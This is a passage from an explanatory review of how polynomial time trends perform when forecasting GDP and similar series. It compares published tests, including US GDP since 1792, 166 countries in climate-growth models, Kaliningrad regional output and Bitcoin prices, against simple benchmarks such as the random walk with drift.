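The outreach is short for such a smooth series because low noise makes the interval narrow, so even a slight curvature soon takes the observations outside it. The outreach therefore measures how long a trend remains statistically compatible with the data, while a planner may care more about how long its errors stay small. The procedure also assumes independent errors, which GDP data rarely have, and Żebrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict kinds of change that are absent from the sample.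 They suggest shrinking the high-order coefficients to lengthen the outreach, but had not yet tried it.

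## What forecast tests have found

If the reasoning so far is right, higher-degree polynomials should forecast real series less accurately than simple methods, and the gap should widen with the horizon. A test can check this only if the competing methods forecast the same years, the analyst fixes the window and the degree before seeing the outcomes, and the methods include a simple benchmark. Most of the published tests below don't meet all three conditions, so this section adds new calculations from their data to fill some of the gaps.

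### Yearly changes in US growth since 1792

Ioan and Ioan (2013), in *The Evolution of GDP in USA Using Polynomial Regression Analysis*, tested polynomials of degree 1 to 7 on US real GDP from 1792 to 2012. They forecast the yearly change in the growth rate (3 percentage points if growth rose from 2% to 5%). For each degree, they made rolling one-year-ahead forecasts from fixed-length windows. They tried lengths of up to 90 years and kept the one with the lowest RMSE.

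The table gives their results in percentage points. The "no change" column is a new calculation from their data. It shows the RMSE, over the same years, of always forecasting that growth will stay the same as in the latest year.

| Degree | Window, years | First forecast | RMSE | RMSE of no change | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1813 | 5.45 | 5.34 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 23 | 1815 | 5.58 | 5.36 | 20.0 |
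| 3 | 39 | 1831 | 5.70 | 5.56 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 76 | 1868 | 5.91 | 5.94 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 89 | 1881 | 6.61 | 6.11 | 19.6 |
| 6 | 78 | 1870 | 7.02 | 5.97 | 23.2 |
| 7 | 14 | 1806 | 10.30 | 5.29 | 40.0 |

Ioan and Ioan conclude that forecast error rises with the polynomial's degree. That holds for degrees 5 to 7, but the rise from degree 1 to degree 4 comes from the choice of test years. Forecasts from a 21-year window can start in 1813, while those from a 76-year window can't start until 1868, and recorded growth was much steadier between those dates than afterwards. The no-change forecast gets worse by a similar amount over the same sets of test years. The line is 2% less accurate than the no-change forecast, the quadratic 4% and the cubic 3%, while the quartic is 0.4% more accurate. At degree 7, the polynomial's RMSE is almost twice that of the no-change forecast.

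Ioan and Ioan preferred the quartic because it had the smallest maximum error, but that maximum comes from a single year, 1930, out of 145. The cubic's largest error was only 0.3 points bigger, and its test covered 37 more years. On this measure the quartic still does slightly better than simple benchmarks such as the no-change forecast, whose largest error from 1868 onwards was 18.0 points. On average, though, it is clearly less accurate than a forecast of 4.3% growth for every year after 1867, which was the average rate up to then. That constant forecast has an RMSE of 5.0 points, compared with 5.9 for the quartic.

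In 57% of years, the quartic also correctly predicted whether growth would rise or fall, which Ioan and Ioan call "somewhat reasonable". Predicting a rise whenever growth had been below 4.3%, and a fall whenever it had been above, would have been right in about two-thirds of the same years. The polynomials also had an advantage, because Ioan and Ioan chose each window from up to 89 candidates using the same errors they then reported, whereas the 4.3% rule uses only data from before the test.

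The quartic predicted that US output would grow by 3.13% in 2013. Ioan and Ioan took an outside estimate of 2.72% as confirmation, but that estimate was also a forecast, since their article appeared in 2013. Repeating the 2012 growth rate of 2.84% would have come closer to the estimate. Actual growth was about 2%.

### US GDP one and five years ahead

Ioan and Ioan forecast only one year ahead, starting each forecast from the latest actual growth rate. The next table shows the results of a test on their GDP figures that is closer to ordinary trend extrapolation. Polynomials were fitted to the logarithm of US real GDP over 15-year windows ending every fifth year from 1962 to 2007. Each fit was used to forecast one year and five years ahead, giving ten forecasts at each horizon. The errors are RMSEs in hundredths of a log unit, roughly equivalent to percentages.

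| Method | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 4.1 | 16.0 |
| Random walk with drift | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Log-linear trend | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Cubic in the logarithm | 3.3 | 22.7 |

One year ahead, the three fitted curves are about equally accurate, and the random walk with drift is more accurate than all of them because it starts from the latest value. Five years ahead, the cubic's error is three times that of the log-linear trend and larger than the error from assuming no growth. These results broadly match the earlier calculations for polynomials fitted to a random walk with drift.

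The cubic fitted to 1978–1992 predicted that output would fall by 19% by 1997, but output rose by 19%. An analyst in 1992 would have had good statistical grounds for choosing that cubic, since its R² was 0.988, compared with 0.965 for the log-linear trend, and even its AICc was better. The log-linear trend's forecast for 1997 was less than 1% too low. The cubic fitted to 1983–1997 overestimated growth, predicting 48% by 2002 when output grew by 17%.

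The quadratic beat the log-linear trend at three of the ten origins, in its five-year forecasts for 1977, 1982 and 2012. In each case, growth had already slowed within the window and then stayed slow, or a recession followed. At the other seven origins, the quadratic's bend did not continue, and the resulting errors outweighed its successes. The cubic beat the log-linear trend twice, for 1967 and 2012.

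Ten forecasts are too few to rank methods with similar errors. More than half of the log-linear trend's total squared error at five years comes from the forecast made in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Without that forecast, the log-linear trend has an RMSE of 5.3 and the random walk with drift 5.7, which reverses their order. The cubic's RMSE is then 23.8, so its poor result does not depend on the crisis. The test also uses revised GDP figures that forecasters did not have at the time.

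### Country trends in 166 economies

Research on climate and economic growth has produced a much larger test. In *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) compared 800 statistical models to find which best link a country's temperature to its GDP. They used GDP per head in 166 countries from 1960 to 2010, a total of 6,584 yearly observations. The models differed in how they treated temperature and rainfall, and in whether they gave each country its own linear, quadratic or cubic time trend in growth, or none.

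Country trends of degree 1, 2 and 3 in growth correspond to trends of degree 2, 3 and 4 in log GDP. Models without a country trend still allow each country its own average growth rate, which corresponds to a straight line in log GDP. The comparison in log GDP is therefore between a straight line and polynomials of degree 2 to 4.

In the main test, Newell and colleagues fitted each model to about 20 years of data and scored it on the next five years, repeating this for fits ending in 1985, 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. The 200 models without country trends had RMSEs between 4.97 and 5.35 percentage points of growth. All 600 models with country trends had larger errors, and the errors rose with the degree of the trend. Some high-degree models had RMSEs above 12 points, the upper limit of the paper's chart.

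The standard deviation of growth across the whole sample was 6.03 points, which is about the error a forecaster would make by always predicting average growth. Of the 800 models, 63% had larger errors. All of those models included trends, so 84% of the models with trends did worse than a forecast of average growth.

An influential 2015 model by Burke and colleagues, which gives every country a quadratic trend in growth, had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 6.12 points. Newell and colleagues note that Burke and colleagues had preferred quadratic trends partly because these trends fitted past data more accurately.

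Newell and colleagues also ran the test backwards, fitting models to later years and predicting the five years before. The models without trends again had the smallest errors, between 4.88 and 5.15 points. The researchers then used a statistical procedure that discards models until the errors of the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable. It kept 60 models in the forward test and 53 in the backward one, none with a country trend.

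Some trends that made forecasts worse reduced errors when the test no longer required extrapolation. Newell and colleagues divided the observations at random into five groups and predicted each group from the other four, so most of the missing years had observed years on both sides. Among models that controlled only for worldwide yearly shocks, errors fell as the trend's degree rose, up to the quadratic trend in growth, but the cubic trend gave the largest errors of all.

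The study by Newell and colleagues gives the strongest direct evidence against using polynomial trends to forecast GDP, because it covers many countries and several forecast origins. They deliberately kept the test periods short, at five years, and expect that longer ones would have made the trends look even worse.

However, the test differs somewhat from real forecasting. Before splitting the data, Newell and colleagues subtracted each country's average growth over the whole period and the average growth of all countries, or of the country's region, in each year. A real forecaster does not know a country's future average, and estimating it from past data is the main difficulty for a constant-growth forecast. Subtracting it in advance may therefore have favoured the models without trends. The test also measures errors in yearly growth rates, and growth errors that persist for five years add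 up in the level of GDP.

The choice of trend also affected the climate results. Fitted to the sample used by Newell and colleagues, the model of Burke and colleagues with quadratic country trends implies that unchecked warming would cost 49% of world GDP by 2100. Burke and colleagues had estimated a 23% loss on a sample about 4% larger. When Newell and colleagues replaced the country trends with separate yearly effects for each region, the same model implied a modest gain.

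### Trends as controls

A trend that forecasts poorly can still be useful as a control. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2025), in *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, object that Newell and colleagues rejected all models with country trends because the trends extrapolated badly. Researchers measuring the effect of weather on growth need a trend only to remove slow changes, such as a country's industrialisation, that might otherwise look like effects of a slowly warming climate.

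Schötz and colleagues agree with the forecasting result, writing that extrapolating a polynomial "can only be predictive under very strong assumptions". They therefore subtract each country's trend over the whole period, including the test years, and ask only whether weather explains what is left. This avoids extrapolating the trend, but it also means their method can't forecast GDP.

Schötz and colleagues don't recommend polynomials as controls either. After subtracting polynomial trends from growth in 203 countries, they found that growth rates 3 to 14 years apart were negatively correlated, though they weren't in the original data. These false cycles resemble the ones that appear when an analyst subtracts a line from a random walk. They prefer to fit a separate straight line around each year, using the 10 to 12 years on either side, which left the fewest artificial correlations.

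Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026) repeat both points in the journal version, *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, and warn that trends extended forward are "not guaranteed to remain predictive".

One study ran 1,152 forecasting experiments, using up to 708 climate variables to predict deviations in growth after 1997, 2002 or 2007. Only 290 beat a forecast of zero deviation. In the version the researchers trusted most, the best model explained 0.19% of the variation. The experiments did not test polynomials, but they show how hard these deviations are to predict. A flexible curve that follows them closely within the sample is therefore unlikely to capture anything that helps forecast later years.

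Schötz and colleagues also found data errors large enough that they could change the result of a forecast test. An early version of a database of regional economies showed output per head in Madrid falling by almost 90% between 1994 and 1995, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. The corrected version shows a rise of about 5%. A forecast that repeated the 1994 value would have been about nine times the 1995 figure in the old data. In an RMSE, one such error can outweigh the errors from hundreds of ordinary years and regions.

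### Six forecasts for Kaliningrad

The earlier Kaliningrad examples used only a few forecast origins, mostly to forecast several years ahead. Карлов and Мнацаканян tested one-year-ahead forecasts on six seven-year windows, from 2010–2016 to 2015–2021. The table extends their test to higher degrees and two benchmarks. It gives each forecast's error as a percentage of the actual value, with a plus sign for forecasts that were too high. The averages ignore the signs, and the last row covers the four windows for which a three-year forecast can be checked.

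| Forecast for | Line | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic | Drift | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −3.6 | +2.9 | +17.5 | +10.7 | +2.2 | −5.8 |
| 2018 | −3.6 | +4.7 | +0.3 | −18.1 | −2.1 | −8.7 |
| 2019 | +2.0 | +6.9 | −2.4 | +2.3 | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| 2020 | +7.2 | +4.3 | −1.5 | +1.8 | +4.8 | −2.4 |
| 2021 | −11.2 | −17.4 | −20.7 | −17.3 | −14.5 | −19.7 |
| 2022 | −2.4 | +2.2 | +21.3 | +40.7 | +5.1 | −2.3 |
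| Average, 1 year ahead | 5.0 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Average, 3 years ahead | 4.6 | 11.7 | 35.6 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 20.3 |

One year ahead, the average error rises with each degree. Three years ahead, it rises much faster with degree, and the cubic's is almost eight times the line's. The line and the random walk with drift are almost as accurate at three years as at one, though the two rows cover different target years.

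Six forecasts from one region are weak evidence, especially because neighbouring windows share six of their seven years. The jump in output in 2021 also strongly affects the results. Without that year, the random walk with drift has the lowest average error in the one-year test (3.3%), followed by the line (3.8%) and the quadratic (4.2%), though these three are too close to rank. The cubic and quartic still have much larger errors, 8.6% and 14.7%.

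The cubic's forecasts also show how a short test can mislead. From 2018 to 2020 they were off by an average of 1.4%, compared with 4.3% for the line, so an analyst reviewing those three years would have had good reason to switch to the cubic. Its next two forecasts missed by more than 20%, one too high and the other too low.

Карлов and Мнацаканян report an average error of 4.91% for the straight line instead of 5.0% because some of their fitted lines are slightly different. They also tried equations that link output to other indicators. They report average errors of 5.4% for an equation using life expectancy and 4.4% for one using the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, and conclude that the Gini equation is slightly more accurate. However, their table repeats the Gini equation's 2018 error, 0.33 thousand roubles, for 2019, when the forecast was 547 thousand and the actual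 value 517 thousand, a difference of 30 thousand. With the correct error, the average rises to 5.4%, so neither indicator improved on a straight line through time.

The article has two more comparisons of a line with a quadratic, for the indicators themselves. One uses life expectancy in Kaliningrad, which rose until 2019 and then dropped to 71.0 years in 2021. A line fitted to 2015–2021 has an R² of 0.13, and a quadratic has an R² of 0.85. Карлов and Мнацаканян chose the quadratic, which extended the drop and forecast 70.4 years for 2022. The line forecast 73.0, and the actual figure was 73.1.

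For the Gini coefficient, replacing the 2010–2016 line with a quadratic raised R² from 0.32 to 0.75, but the quadratic's forecast for 2017 missed by 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the line. A curve did slightly better than the line in one other case. When life expectancy fell unexpectedly in 2021, a curve based on a power of 0.69 missed by 3.0 years, compared with 3.3 for the line. That curve rises ever more slowly and never turns down, so it can't produce the swings of a quadratic or cubic.

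### Bitcoin's price and the choice of curve

In *Bitcoin's Power Law*, Baquero and Menezes (2026) tested flexible curves on Bitcoin's price, which is a market price rather than a measure of output and has grown far faster than any economy. They fitted the curves to the base-10 logarithm of 5,699 daily prices from August 2010 to March 2026, so an error of 0.30 means that the forecast is off by a factor of two. The curves they define include polynomials of degree 2, 3 and 9 in time. The degree-9 polynomial has ten coefficients, the same number as a model that adds up three S-shaped curves.

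Within the sample, the three S-curves clearly fit best, even against the polynomial with the same number of coefficients. Baquero and Menezes then made forecasts from 1 January of each year from 2014 to 2024, for horizons between one month and two years, using only earlier data to estimate each model. Over one to three months, repeating the latest price was most accurate. Over one to two years, the S-curves were among the worst methods. The best was a power law with only two coefficients:

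log₁₀ P = c + α log₁₀ t,

where P is the price and t is the number of days since the first Bitcoin block in January 2009. At these longer horizons, it was significantly more accurate than the competing trend curves and than standard benchmarks such as the random walk with drift.

The power law is equivalent to P = Ctᵅ, where C is a constant. Baquero and Menezes estimate α at 5.64, so the curve that forecast best contains a higher power of time than most polynomial trends. It forecasts well partly because it has no other free terms. A polynomial of degree 6 can change direction several times, while the power law can only rise, with percentage growth that slows in a fixed way. It implies growth of about 37% in the year after March 2026 and about 23% in the year after March 2036. The result supports the view that free coefficients harm forecasts more than high powers do.

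Researchers proposed the power law after seeing how Bitcoin's price had behaved, which makes its success less impressive. A forecaster in 2014 would have had little reason to choose this curve over many others. The estimated exponent also depends on the date from which time is counted, and varies by nearly a factor of three when Baquero and Menezes move that date back by up to 5,000 days. There are only eleven forecasts at each horizon, all for one asset, and the two-year forecasts overlap.

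In one case in the test, a fixed curve did beat a random walk with drift at long horizons. In the US data above, the two were about equal after five years. A fixed trend with few free coefficients can therefore be a reasonable long-range forecast, but the forecaster still needs a reason other than its fit to believe that its shape will last.
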